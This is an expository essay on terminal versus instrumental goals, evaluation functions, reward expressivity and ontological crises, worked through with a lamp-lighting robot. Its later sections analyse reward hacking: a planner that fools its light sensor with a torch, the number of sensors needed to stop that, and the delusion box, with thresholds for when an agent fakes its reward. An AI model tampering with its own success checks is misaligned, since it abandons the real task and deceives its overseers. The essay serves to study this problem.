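# Terminal goals, instrumental goals and evaluation functions in a simple AI

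## The parts of a simple goal-seeking program

A goal-seeking program stores a description of a desired state and chooses actions that it predicts will bring that state about. Chess engines and the control software of mobile robots work this way. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) divide the goals of such a program into two kinds. The program pursues a *terminal goal* for its own sake. It pursues an *instrumental goal*, or subgoal, only because it predicts that doing so will help it reach another goal. For a delivery robot, getting the parcel to its address is the terminal goal and reaching the lift is an instrumental one.

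Moral philosophers have long drawn the same distinction between ends and means, and people handle it easily in daily life. A program, however, needs a part that measures whether its goal is met, and that part produces an output, such as the word "true" or a number. This raises the question of whether the program is pursuing the state of the world or the output. The question hardly seems worth asking about a fifty-line program, since the programmer can point to the line that contains the goal. It is harder to dismiss when the program learns its goal from examples, runs short of computing time or can rewrite its own code.

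### A robot, a locked door and a lamp

A simple example is a robot whose only job is to light a lamp. The lamp is in a locked room, and the key hangs in the corridor where the robot starts. For the robot's purposes, the world has four states: *start*, *has key*, *door open* and *lamp lit*. The robot moves from each state to the next by taking the key, unlocking the door, and going in to press the switch. The program counts the lamp as lit when the reading from the robot's light sensor passes a set threshold.

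Shakey, a mobile robot that the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s, had a task much like this one. It planned its moves in a small world of rooms, boxes and light switches. An exercise from MIT's *Artificial Intelligence* course lists its six actions: going to a place, pushing a box, climbing onto a box, climbing down, turning a light on and turning it off. To turn on a light, Shakey had to be on top of a box at the switch, so a plan for lighting a room might begin with pushing a box to the switch. The real robot could not climb a box or flip a switch, but its planner could still find and print plans that included those actions.

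The lamp robot's program has five parts. The *goal representation* is the form in which the program stores its goal. Here it is a condition on states, "the lamp is lit". Another program might store a *utility function*, which assigns each possible outcome a number for how good it is, or a concept learned from examples. The *world-model* is the program's account of how the world is and how actions change it, such as that the robot is in the corridor, the door is locked, and the key opens the door. The *planner* searches for actions whose predicted results score well.

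The remaining two parts give scores. The *success check* returns whether, or how far, the world meets the goal. In the lamp robot, it compares the sensor reading with the threshold. It uses only that reading, so a torch held against the sensor would also satisfy it. The *value estimate* is a stored score for how much future success is expected from a given state. Holding the key doesn't light the lamp, but it makes a lit lamp more likely, so a state where the robot has the key gets a higher score than one where it doesn't.

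### Once round the loop

The robot's camera first picks up a key on a hook and a closed door, and its light sensor gives a low reading. The program updates the world-model with these observations, which place the robot in *start*. The planner then generates candidate plans. One is to take the key, unlock the door and press the switch. Another is to ram the door and, if it gives way, press the switch. A third is to stay put. The program uses the world-model to predict the results of each plan and scores the predictions.

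Suppose each of the key plan's three steps works nine times in ten and any failure is final, because a dropped key falls down a drain, a jammed key snaps and a bad switch blows the fuse. The key plan then lights the lamp with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Ramming opens the door one time in ten, and the switch still has to work, so that plan's probability is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Staying put gives 0. The key plan scores highest, so the robot carries out its first step, taking the key. The sensor still reads dark, so the success check returns "false" and the loop starts again from *has key*. If nothing goes wrong, the check returns "true" at the end of the third pass and the robot stops.

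Shakey ran through a similar cycle. According to Williams College's *Development of STRIPS for real-world robotics*, a supervising program, PLANEX, accepted goals from the user, used the planner STRIPS to generate plans, and executed them by calling the robot's movement routines. PLANEX also tracked the current state of the world and compared it with the preconditions of the remaining steps.

That comparison tests whether the plan is still on course, not whether the goal holds. The lamp robot can complete every step and still fail if the bulb is dead. A caretaker may also light the lamp while the robot is reaching for the key, so that the goal holds although the plan has barely begun. A program that only ticked off finished steps would get both cases wrong, so the success check has to take its input from the world.

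### Two jobs under one name

"Evaluation function" can refer to any function that scores a state, an outcome or a plan. The success check and the value estimate both fit that description, and a good deal of confusion comes from merging them. In the lamp robot they give plainly different answers:

| State | Success check | Value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *start* | false | 0.729 |
| *has key* | false | 0.81 |
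| *door open* | false | 0.9 |
| *lamp lit* | true | 1 |

Each value estimate here is the chance that the lamp ends up lit if the robot follows the best plan from that state. These estimates depend on the world-model. If the robot discovers that the key belongs to another door, the estimate for *has key* drops from 0.81 to 0.09, because ramming is now the best plan left. The success check doesn't change, because what counts as a lit lamp doesn't depend on which door the key opens.

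Chess programs have the same two parts. One scores mid-game positions by counting pieces and weighing their placement, and the other tests for checkmate. Chess programmers normally use "evaluation function" to mean the mid-game score. In arguments about what a machine's goal really is, people often mean something closer to the checkmate test, and they can switch between the two meanings without noticing. The lamp robot acts to raise its evaluation in the sense that the value estimates rise along a good plan. This doesn't mean it would settle for a high estimate, since it goes straight on to the switch after reaching *door open*, which scores 0.9.

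The program also uses the goal condition before the robot moves. When the planner compares plans, it tests whether the lamp is lit in each *predicted* outcome. These outcomes exist only in the world-model, so the test uses no sensor. The success check runs afterwards, on a real sensor reading.

### Utility belongs to outcomes, expected utility to actions

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky observes that English uses the same verb, "want", for saving a sister's life and for giving her penicillin. He first distinguishes the two in a way close to the definitions above, saying that people desire instrumental things strictly because of their anticipated consequences, and terminal things without that condition. He then gives a counterexample in which he would not give his sister the penicillin because saving her would cause a black hole to swallow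 the Earth. Her life would then seem to be valuable only on condition of its consequences, and so not a terminal value, which is plainly wrong.

Yudkowsky's remedy is to leave English behind and describe an ideal decision system with four elements: a list of possible outcomes, a list of possible actions, a utility function U that assigns each outcome a number, and a probability function P that gives, for each action, the probability of each outcome. The *expected utility* of an action *a* is the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of the outcome's utility times its probability given that action:

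EU(*a*) = Σ U(*o*) × P(*o* | *a*)

The system picks the action with the highest expected utility. In his example, the sister's survival has utility 1 and her death 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't. These are also the expected utilities of the two actions, so the system gives her penicillin. The lamp robot's scores of 0.729, 0.09 and 0 are also expected utilities, with a lit lamp worth 1 and a dark one worth 0.

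A utility is a number assigned to an outcome, and an expected utility is a number assigned to an action. Yudkowsky calls confusing the two a "type error", the programming term for supplying one kind of data where another is required. He gives the example of a philosopher who claims that a mother helps her son only for the sake of her own happiness. When someone objects that mothers have died pushing their sons out of the path of a truck, the philosopher replies that such a mother still valued that choice above the others, because of the feeling of importance she attached to it. The philosopher has switched from claiming which outcomes have utility for her to describing the expected utility of her action. Every system of this design takes the action with the highest expected utility, whatever its utility function contains, so the fact that she took that action is no evidence that she was aiming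 at a state of her own mind.

In this scheme, the utility function represents terminal values. The black hole stops being a puzzle, because "sister recovers, then the Earth is destroyed" is a single outcome with its own low utility. Instrumental values no longer appear, because actions lead directly to outcomes. The key and the door affect the calculation only through the probabilities.

Instrumental goals reappear when the program represents chains of cause and effect. If some state B tends to lead to C however B came about, a planner seeking C can first work out how to reach B. Desirability then passes back from the lamp to the door and from the door to the key. This saves a great deal of computation, since the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. In Yudkowsky's view, instrumental value is only a way to save this computation, and a program should discard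 the shortcut wherever the regularity behind it fails. A person who wants to drive to the shop needs to get into the car, but will not rip off its door with a steam shovel to do so. Similarly, if the lamp robot blew the door open and cut the power cable in the process, it would reach *door open*, but the 0.9 in the table would no longer apply.

Instrumental values therefore depend entirely on beliefs once the utility function is fixed. Someone who came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia would stop wanting to give it, even though they valued the sister's life as much as before. Yudkowsky's earlier *Creating Friendly AI* calls a goal system "cleanly causal" if one can view it as containing only decisions, top-level goals and beliefs, where every subgoal is just a belief about what leads to what.

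Arbital's online reference entry *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* explains the same idea in terms of where value is located. It describes reality as a web of events connected by cause and effect. One can usually judge an event's terminal value from that event alone, but its instrumental value depends on what happens later. Adding up instrumental values therefore risks counting the same good several times. In the lamp robot, the scores for *has key*, *door open* and *lamp lit* add up to 0.81 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.71, although they all come from one lit lamp with a utility of 1.

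### The exchange of 2015

All this assumes that a program can have a utility function about the world. In 2015 a commenter called pinyaka questioned that assumption on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. The thread, *[LINK] Wait But Why—The AI Revolution Part 2*, began with a popular article on superintelligent AI, in which a machine whose job is to write cards by hand becomes enormously capable and keeps writing cards. Pinyaka asked why it would keep writing them. To train such a machine, its makers need a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state or step, and the machine learns to maximise the total over time. Pinyaka argued that a machine that understood its own workings could disconnect the reward from handwriting and attach it to anything else.

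An anonymous commenter replied that the relation between goals in a machine is explicit. A goal is instrumental if its definition refers to another goal, and terminal otherwise. Making a terminal goal is therefore "trivially easy", because the programmer just writes it in the program's formal language of goals and links it to no other goal. The commenter gave the example of a robot whose terminal goal is to shoot its laser at the blue objects in its field of view. In the lamp robot, the programmer would store "the lamp is lit" with no link to another goal, and "the door is open" with a link to the lamp goal. The commenter also suspected that humans have no terminal goals, and thought that pinyaka was reading human psychology into machines.

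pinyaka held that the actual terminal goal was the output of whatever part decides that the machine has met its goal. On this view, hitting the blue object is only a means of making that part return "true". Likewise, lighting the lamp is only a means of making the success check return "true". pinyaka granted that a goal without links is easy to write when the programmer can formally define the wanted behaviour. When nobody can, the designer has to tie the behaviour to some system that evaluates results, which already links the goal to something beyond it. pinyaka wanted to see the non-trivial case, an intelligent system with a terminal goal, but knew of nobody who had built one or proved that it was possible.

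Other participants defended the possibility of goals about the world, using the example of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that acts only to increase the number of paperclips. One pointed out that such a machine values states with many paperclips, rather than states in which its goals have come true. Another sketched a program whose utility function counts the paperclips in its own model of the universe. This program would reject a plan to fool its sensors because it would predict that the plan produces no real paperclips. Yudkowsky had made a related point in 2007. He argued that a decision-maker has to *imagine* that the son is alive in order to choose the action that saves him, but the thought is about the son himself, and the action is meant to keep him alive rather than to produce a thought of him alive.

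pinyaka thought that these replies assumed what they had to prove. Some component compares the world with the wanted state, and only the output of that component moves the machine. To make a machine keep its wanted state the same over time, a designer would have to add a further evaluator, and then the same question arises about the output of that one.

In the lamp robot, the disagreement is about what the planner scores. It could score each plan by whether the *lamp* is lit in the predicted outcome or by whether the *check* returns "true". For the plans considered so far, and with a working sensor, both methods give 0.729, 0.09 and 0, so the robot takes the key either way. The scores differ only for plans in which the check's result doesn't match whether the lamp is lit. The anonymous commenter's recipe requires a programmer who can write the condition about the lamp. pinyaka doubted that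 anyone could write such a condition for a system too complicated to specify by hand.

pinyaka did come round in the end. After another participant linked to *Creating Friendly AI*, pinyaka wrote "Okay, I am convinced", and credited its account of the order in which a system evaluates goals and subgoals. The concession concerned systems in which that order is well defined, and it left aside "whatever problems there may be with value stability", that is, with keeping a machine's goals the same as the machine changes.

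## How a goal is written down

A machine can seem to pursue a goal without having one stored inside it. Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a robot with a camera and a laser that rolls forward, sweeps the camera round and averages the colour values of the pixels. Whenever the blue component passes a threshold, the robot fires at the part of the scene that looks blue. Anyone watching would conclude that its goal is to get rid of blue things. Yet in a room where a grey projector projects a blue hologram, the robot ignores the projector and shoots through the hologram, however often it enters the room. If someone fits a lens that inverts colours, the robot starts shooting at yellow objects and doesn't try to remove the lens.

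Adding a side module with human-level intelligence, which knows what a hologram is, doesn't change the robot's behavior, because the code that fires the laser never uses the module's output. Alexander calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". Whoever commissioned the robot wanted to destroy blue things, but the robot doesn't have that goal, because they turned it into a rule about pixels.

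A lamp robot could work the same way. Its whole program would be a script: take the key, unlock the door, go in, press the switch. On an ordinary day the script lights the lamp, just as the planning robot does. But if the caretaker has already lit the lamp and the switch is a button that toggles it, the script turns the lamp off.

### What a stored goal adds

Yudkowsky separates the two designs more sharply in *Creating Friendly AI*. He imagines an adding machine that crawls from number to number and adds something to each. It adds 5 to 62, 4 to 63 and 2 to 65. An observer guesses that its goal is 67 and predicts that it will add 3 to 64. Two different mechanisms would make that prediction correct. One machine stores the number 67 and subtracts the number it has reached from 67 to find how much to add. The other has a list of reflexes, which evolution built up one at a time.

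At 61, the subtracting machine adds 6 to reach 67. The machine with the list may add 8 and reach 69, because it has not yet acquired a working reflex for 61. If 68 later becomes the useful number, the subtracting machine needs only one change, while the other machine's reflexes have to be changed one by one.

Rohin Shah makes a similar comparison in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), using two tic-tac-toe programs. One reads the rules and searches for the move that leaves it best off against the opponent's best replies. The other looks up each move in a giant table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching program then still plays perfectly, while the table loses to almost anybody. Shah argues that people ascribe a goal to a system to predict what it will do in new circumstances, and that the table gives them no basis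 for such predictions. Replying to a reader, he conceded that somebody's goal had determined the table's entries, but added that this goal need not be inside the program.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest that combining with new knowledge in this way is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. Psychologists test animals for it by moving the water in a maze. If a rat with little training stops going to the old spot, they take that as evidence of a goal rather than a habit. Abel and Ho also separate a goal's form, which may be a formula or a set of numbers, from its meaning, which is how it ranks behaviours. One can therefore write the lamp goal in several forms and ask which rankings each can produce.

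### A condition on states

The lamp robot stores the goal "the lamp is lit", which doesn't specify whether the lamp must come on once or stay on. *Linear temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, can specify this with its operators "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) includes linear temporal logic among 17 ways of specifying an objective.

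"Eventually lit" is true of any history in which the lamp comes on, even if the bulb burns out a second later. "Always lit" is false from the beginning, since the lamp starts dark. A designer who wants the lamp to come on and stay on has to write "eventually always lit". A robot with that goal can't stop after its third step, because the caretaker might switch the lamp off again. "Until" restricts what happens along the way, as in "don't press the switch until the caretaker has left".

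A formula like this is either true or false of a whole history, so Subramani and colleagues score a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each state, by the probability that the formula comes out true. The robot's scores of 0.729, 0.09 and 0 for its three plans are such probabilities. They treat all failures as equally bad and all successes as equally good. Suppose the designer wants to keep the door intact and writes "the lamp is lit and the door is whole". Ramming now scores 0 instead of 0.09. If the key then falls down the drain, ramming and staying put tie at 0, although most people would rather have light behind a broken door than no light.

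Abel, Dabney and colleagues make the same complaint in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) about a standard textbook exercise, in which a program must cross a small grid to a goal square and avoid a square on fire. The instruction to reach the goal as fast as possible doesn't distinguish between walking into the fire and never leaving the start.

### Numbers for outcomes and histories

A utility function can make these distinctions. The designer might assign 1 to a lit lamp with the door whole, 0.6 to a lit lamp with the door broken, and 0 to a dark lamp. With the key gone, ramming has an expected utility of 0.09 × 0.6 = 0.054 and staying put has 0, so the robot rams the door. The 0.6 means that the robot is indifferent between a guaranteed outcome of a lit lamp with the door broken and a gamble with a 60% chance of a lit lamp with the door whole and a 40% chance of a dark lamp.

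The numbers represent only preferences of this kind. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory of utility, showed that if someone's preferences among gambles are consistent, a utility function can represent them, and only its zero point and unit are arbitrary. The values 70, 50 and 20 would therefore give the same choices as 1, 0.6 and 0. Abel and Ho write that a number such as 4.3 means nothing until it refers to an order of preference.

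An outcome can also be an entire history instead of a final state. The designer can then ask the robot to light a lamp without waking the caretaker, even if the room looks the same at the end either way. However, the table would need a number for every possible history, and four states over ten steps give up to 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 of them. Subramani and colleagues note that arbitrary functions of histories capture intuitive kinds of objective but are generally intractable to optimise.

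### A reward for each step

Programs that learn by trial and error usually work with something more compact. A *Markov* reward function assigns a number to the latest step only, which consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. The program maximises the expected value of a discounted sum:

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here R₀ is the reward for the first step, R₁ the reward for the next, and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

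The designer could give the robot a reward of 1 for every step during which the lamp is lit, which comes close to "keep it lit". Or the designer could give a reward of 1 whenever the lamp goes from dark to lit. A robot that kept running could then earn more reward by switching the lamp off and on again, so this doesn't quite mean "light it once". Rewarding only the first lighting requires a record of whether the lamp has been lit before, which a state that records only "lit" or "dark" doesn't contain.

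Discounting also introduces urgency, which the plain condition "eventually lit" lacked. With γ = 0.9 and a single reward of 1 for lighting the lamp, a plan that is certain to light it on the twentieth step is worth 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.135. A plan that has a one-in-five chance of lighting it on the first step, and otherwise never does, is worth 0.2, so it ranks higher. The plain condition ranks the certain plan higher. The designer has to choose γ, and raising it to 0.99 gives the same ranking as the plain condition, because the certain plan is then worth about 0.83.

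### Exactly one lamp

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that every goal and purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Abel and colleagues tested this for Markov rewards by asking whether a designer, Alice, can always find a reward function that conveys the task she has in mind to Bob, a learner who maximises reward. Alice succeeds if every policy she finds acceptable gives Bob a higher expected total reward from the start than every policy she doesn't.

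She can't, and the counterexample needs only two states and two actions. The task is to use each action in exactly one of the states. In the lamp robot's version, the robot passes through two rooms in a fixed order, each with a lamp, and in each room it either presses the switch or walks on. It must light exactly one lamp, but it can be either one. The state records only which room the robot is in.

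Let *p*₁ and *w*₁ be the rewards for pressing and walking on in the first room, and let *p*₂ and *w*₂ be the discounted rewards for the same actions in the second room.

| What the robot does | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| lights the first lamp only | *p*₁ + *w*₂ | yes |
| lights the second lamp only | *w*₁ + *p*₂ | yes |
| lights both | *p*₁ + *p*₂ | no |
| lights neither | *w*₁ + *w*₂ | no |

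The two acceptable totals add up to *p*₁ + *w*₁ + *p*₂ + *w*₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Both acceptable totals therefore can't be larger than both unacceptable ones, whatever the rewards or the discount factor. Whether Alice wants the robot to press in the second room depends on what it did in the first, and a reward that depends only on the present step can't reflect that.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Alice can still reward "light the first lamp and leave the second", which is acceptable behaviour, but she can't leave the choice open. Another of the paper's counterexamples is weaker, because it requires a reward that separates two policies which differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Still, the problem also arises outside hand-picked cases. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in environments that mostly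 had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no Markov reward could express, and the proportion that one could express fell as the policies within a set became less alike.

Abel and colleagues give a procedure, based on linear programming, that finds a suitable reward function whenever one exists and reports when none does. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. They also prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function works in all of them, so Alice has to know which environment Bob will be working in.

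Alice can fix this by enlarging the state. If the state in the second room also records whether the first lamp is lit, she can give a reward of 1 for pressing when it is dark and 1 for walking on when it is lit. Bowling and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), therefore describe the limits that Abel's group found as limits on rewards that are Markov with respect to the *same* state space. Engineers often add the missing memory with a *reward machine*, a small automaton that runs alongside the program, changes its own state as events occur, and sets the reward accordingly. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that such a machine keeps enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward back into a Markov one, so that ordinary learning algorithms can use it. The running example in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026)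 is an office world in which the agent must complete three subtasks in a fixed order and receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for them.

Another fix is to use several reward numbers at each step instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some reward of this kind characterises that set. In the two-room case, one number could be used to require at least one press and another to require at most one.

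Subramani and colleagues proved that reward machines, linear temporal logic and the long-run average of reward can each express a task that the other two cannot. They also found no way of writing down a goal that was both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

### A pointer to a learned concept

All the forms so far assume that the designer can define "lit". People can often recognise a state that nobody can define, and the program can learn from their judgements. Subramani and colleagues mention a simulated robot that learned to do backflips using a reward model trained on human feedback. For the lamp robot, the stored goal might be "a scene that the classifier scores above 0.9", where the classifier has learned from photographs of rooms that people thought were well lit for reading. The stored goal then refers to the classifier, which determines what counts as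 "well lit". This form can express goals that nobody could write as a formula, but the classifier may learn to count different scenes as well lit than the designer wanted.

The form of a learned concept also limits it. Subramani and colleagues point out that most reward models take in a single step and output a number, so they have the limits of Markov reward. The model in *Rewarding DINO* (2026) predicts rewards for robot tasks from camera images, which can leave out part of the scene even within a single step, and it gives identical images the same reward even if they hide different situations. If a screen stands in front of the lamp, such a model can't reward the robot for what happens behind the screen. In the paper's simulated tasks, two cameras usually showed the whole scene. Where they didn't, a model with memory could do better.

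The researchers also didn't train this model to detect success, because completed attempts should all get equal scores, and a model that outputs real numbers can hardly produce those. A lamp robot with this kind of goal could rank rooms from dark to bright, but it couldn't use the ranking to decide when to stop.

### What makes a goal terminal

In these representations, "terminal" describes a goal's position. Yudkowsky defines a top-level goal as the root of a network of goals. Within such a network, "the door is open" is a child of the lamp goal and a parent of "the robot has the key". The Alignment Forum wiki entry *Terminal Value* uses the term only for the top level of the system's own hierarchy, not for the purpose for which people built the system.

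The wiki's chess example shows how hard it is to keep the programmer's purpose out of a description of the program's goals. The example is a simple program that tries to maximise the value of its pieces three turns ahead. The entry classes this as an instrumental value that serves the program's "implicit terminal value of winning the game". But if the program contains no test for checkmate, winning is the programmer's purpose, and by the entry's own definition the value of the pieces is the program's terminal goal.

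A network of goals at least shows which goal serves which. A utility function does not. Suppose the designer of the lamp robot writes

U = 1 × (lamp is lit) + 0.2 × (robot has the key)

and means the second term only as a nudge in the right direction. Nothing in the formula records that intention. Now someone props the door open. Going straight to the switch has an expected utility of 0.9. Picking up the key first, which works nine times in ten, adds 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and doesn't affect the lamp, for a total of 1.08. The robot therefore fetches a key it has no use for. With a goal network, it would have dropped the key as soon as the door stood open.

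Reward functions have the same ambiguity. Abel and colleagues cite Jonathan Sorg's distinction between reward that defines the task and reward that serves as "bread crumbs" to help the agent learn it. A reward function represents both as numbers attached to steps.

In 2015, pinyaka's anonymous opponent proposed writing the goal in a formal language and linking it to no other goal. In a goal network, the program derives a subgoal's desirability from its parents, so an unlinked goal, which has no parents, keeps its value whatever the program learns about consequences. If lighting the lamp is such a goal, it is worth as much as before even when the robot discovers that nobody ever enters the room.

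A missing link between a goal and its parent goal looks the same whether the designer left it out on purpose or forgot it. Yudkowsky describes an AI that controls a city's traffic. If avoiding congestion is a child goal of getting people where they want to go without harm to others, the parent goal rules out running over pedestrians to speed up traffic. If the AI treats congestion as bad in itself, with no link to another goal, it might run them over without malice or fanaticism, because none of its goals would count against doing so.

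The recipe also works only if the planner uses the network. If someone added a file to Alexander's robot containing the goal "destroy blue objects", with no links, the robot would still follow its pixel rule and shoot at holograms. Even a goal with no link to another goal depends on the program's world-model. For example, the term "lamp" in the condition "the lamp is lit" has a meaning for the program only within that model.

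### When the world-model is replaced

In the comments on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Wei Dai described a version of the robot that does have a goal. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and has a utility function that counts blue cells as bad. It behaves just like the original. Wei Dai then asked what this robot "actually wants", given that the real world is not a grid. One commenter replied that it wants whatever leaves the fewest blue cells in its current model, and that this rule probably doesn't match any coherent utility function over the real world.

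That answer works as long as the robot keeps its model. A more capable program will replace its model with a better one, and its goal may then no longer be well defined. De Blanc (2011) explained this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His example is a program that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, the new model may contain no atoms as clearly defined objects, which would leave the utility function with nothing to apply to. The lamp robot could face a smaller version of this problem. Its first model has a lamp that is either lit or dark, but a finer model might describe a tube that brightens and dims a hundred times a second, with no single state that corresponds to "lit".

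De Blanc's solution is to translate the utility function. He treats each model as a finite set of hidden states. For every action, a table T gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. He then looks for a map φ that turns each state *n* of the new model into a probability distribution over the states *o* of the old one. The utility of a new state is the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

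U_new(*n*) = Σ φ(*o* | *n*) × U_old(*o*)

To find φ, de Blanc also constructs a map in the opposite direction and requires that each model can simulate the other. If the program translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. He measures the mismatches with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total divergence.

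He tried this on a program whose model of the world is a corridor with four places and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. The program can detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its model is then replaced with one of a corridor with five places. In the best of ten runs, the search matched each new end to the old end on the same side, the new second place to the old second, and the new fourth place to the old third. It split the new middle place between the two old inner places, with probabilities of about 0.503 and 0.496. The right-hand end therefore gets a utility of 1 and every other place gets 0, as most people would expect.

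But the ends of a corridor are an easy case. If the goal had been the *third* of the four places, the same map would give 0.496 to the new middle place and 1 to the fourth, so the program would stop one step from the right-hand end. That is correct if the designer meant "next to the right-hand end" but wrong if they meant "two steps from the left". De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the models, which doesn't include what the designer meant.

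De Blanc also calls the method ad hoc and acknowledges that it covers only models with finitely many states and is computationally intractable for large ones. His search got stuck in several inferior solutions along the way. The method assumes that the program keeps the same sensors and motors. He leaves open how to match models whose time steps differ in length, which the flickering lamp would need.

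A program can avoid the crisis if its utility function refers only to its own sensor readings, because the possible readings stay the same when the model changes. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of a universal agent, does this by maximising the values that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build a program care about its effects on its surroundings. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the program may try to manipulate the signal.

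## How the program checks whether it has succeeded

A light sensor's reading is only a stand-in for what the designer cares about, which is the same weakness de Blanc found in reward signals. A bright reading and a lit lamp usually go together because a chain of steps connects them. Light from the lamp reaches the sensor, the sensor converts it into a number, the program uses the number to update its world-model, and the check returns a result. Any of these steps can fail even if the check's code hasn't changed.

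### From the lamp to the verdict

The program can be wrong about whether the lamp is lit even when the sensor works perfectly. A screen may block the light from a lit lamp, or the afternoon sun may fall on the sensor while the lamp is off. The readings themselves can also be wrong, because dust lowers them and a short circuit may hold them at the maximum.

The simple check uses only the reading, not the world-model. A more careful check would use the world-model to estimate how likely the lamp is to be lit, given the reading and everything else the program has recorded. It could then discount a bright reading at noon on a sunny day. But the world-model can also be wrong. If it places the robot in the wrong room, the program will count a bright reading from the neighbour's lamp as success. If it doesn't allow for bulbs burning out, it will still show the lamp as lit long after the bulb has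 failed.

Even the final comparison can go wrong. A threshold that suits a strong bulb is too high for a weaker replacement. A loose bulb can briefly flicker above the threshold, which makes the robot stop even though the room goes dark again.

In all these cases the verdict is mistaken, but the robot did nothing to cause the mistake. A planner can also search for actions that cause such mistakes. If the caretaker happens to shine a torch on the sensor and the check passes, the result is wrong by accident. If the robot picks up the torch because the reading will then pass the threshold, it is tampering with what its check reads. The robot needs only an arm to do this, whereas it would need access to the program's code to edit the check itself.

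Such tampering is possible because the sensor is itself an object in the room. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game, which he can see only through the screen and affect only through the controller. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same stuff. The paper calls agents like Alexei "dualistic" and counts AIXI among them, because the theory places the agent outside its environment and connects the two by fixed channels. A chess program is like Alexei, since no legal move changes how it reads the board, while the lamp robot is like Emmy.

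### The torch

Suppose the robot has opened the door and finds a torch on the floor. It has enough charge for one more action. Going to the switch lights the lamp with probability 0.9. Holding the torch to its sensor gives a bright reading with probability 0.99 but leaves the lamp dark. The sensor otherwise works.

| Action | Chance of a bright reading | Chance of a lit lamp |
|---|---|---|
| go to the switch | 0.9 | 0.9 |
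| hold the torch to the sensor | 0.99 | 0 |

Call a program that scores predicted readings a *reading planner*, and one that scores the predicted state of the lamp a *lamp planner*. They choose the action *a* with the highest value of, respectively,

EU(*a*) = P(check returns "true" | *a*)

EU(*a*) = P(lamp is lit | *a*)

The reading planner picks the torch, which it scores at 0.99 against 0.9 for the switch, while the lamp planner picks the switch because it scores the torch at 0 and the switch at 0.9. The two robots differ in one line of the planner. They have the same sensor, success check and world-model, and both correctly predict what the torch will do.

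In 2015 pinyaka claimed that the output of the check is a machine's real terminal goal. This is true of the reading planner, because it predicts what the check will return, and the torch makes "true" more likely. It is not true of the lamp planner, which works out a number from a predicted lamp, uses it to choose an action and then discards it. The 0.9 that its scoring function returned is not its goal, because its predictions contain no later output that an action could raise.

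How a reading planner behaves depends on how hard it is to tamper with the check. If the torch worked only eight times in ten, this planner would go to the switch, and an observer would see nothing wrong with it. A designer might therefore add sensors, each of which takes a separate torch to fool, and make the check require a bright reading from all of them. With ten sensors, and time to reach them all, tampering still works with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, which is higher than the probability of success at the switch. An eleventh sensor lowers the figure to about 0.895, making the switch the better plan. The check needs more protection when the goal is harder to reach. For a robot still in the corridor, whose honest plan succeeds with probability 0.729, the designer would need 32 sensors.

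A reading planner may also behave well until something fails. Suppose the robot has enough charge for two actions. If it tries the switch first and uses the torch only if the reading stays dark, it gets a bright reading with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.999. Trying the torch first and then the switch gives the same probability, 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.999. If the planner breaks the tie by choosing the switch first, the robot lights the lamp nine times in ten and uses the torch only when the switch fails. If the planner discounts later success at all, it starts with the torch.

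### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), turned the torch into a piece of mathematics. They place a *delusion box* between the agent and its surroundings. At every step the agent sends out an ordinary action together with a small program *d*. The surroundings produce an observation, the box runs *d* on it, and the agent receives the result:

observation received = *d*(observation sent)

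At the start, *d* leaves everything unchanged. The agent doesn't know that the box exists, but it can find out by exploring. Ring and Orseau then ask which of four idealised agents, all modelled on AIXI, would use the box. The agents differ in the utility *u*(*h*) that they assign to a history *h* of actions and observations, and in how they weigh later steps.

The *reinforcement-learning agent* receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and its utility is simply the latest reward, *u*(*h*) = *r*ₜ. It can program the box to replace every reward with 1. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the existence of the box, and let *r̄* be its average reward from honest work. Trying the box is worth at least *p*. Honest work is worth at most *p* × *r̄* + (1 − *p*) × 1, on the generous assumption that it would earn full reward in any world without a box. The agent therefore starts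 to use the box no later than when

*p* > 1 / (2 − *r̄*)

It switches by the time *p* reaches about 0.79 if the average is 0.729, or about 0.59 if the average is 0.3.

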